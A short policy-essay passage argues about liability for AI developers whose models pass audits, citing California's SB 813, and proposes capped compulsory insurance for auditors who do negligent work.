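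The law must decide how far passing an audit should protect a developer from liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysed a version of the bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an earlier provision that would have made courts presume that a certified model's developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. That is a better rule because it lets a court ask how thorough the audit was, whereas immunity would have made a lenient certificate extremely valuable.

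Auditors could also be liable for negligent work. A small non-profit couldn't cover the damages from a break-in at a large company, and unlimited liability would drive auditors out of a field that already has too few. Compulsory insurance with a cap on damages would be more practical. It would give outsiders some prospect of compensation and give the insurer its own reason to check the auditor's work.
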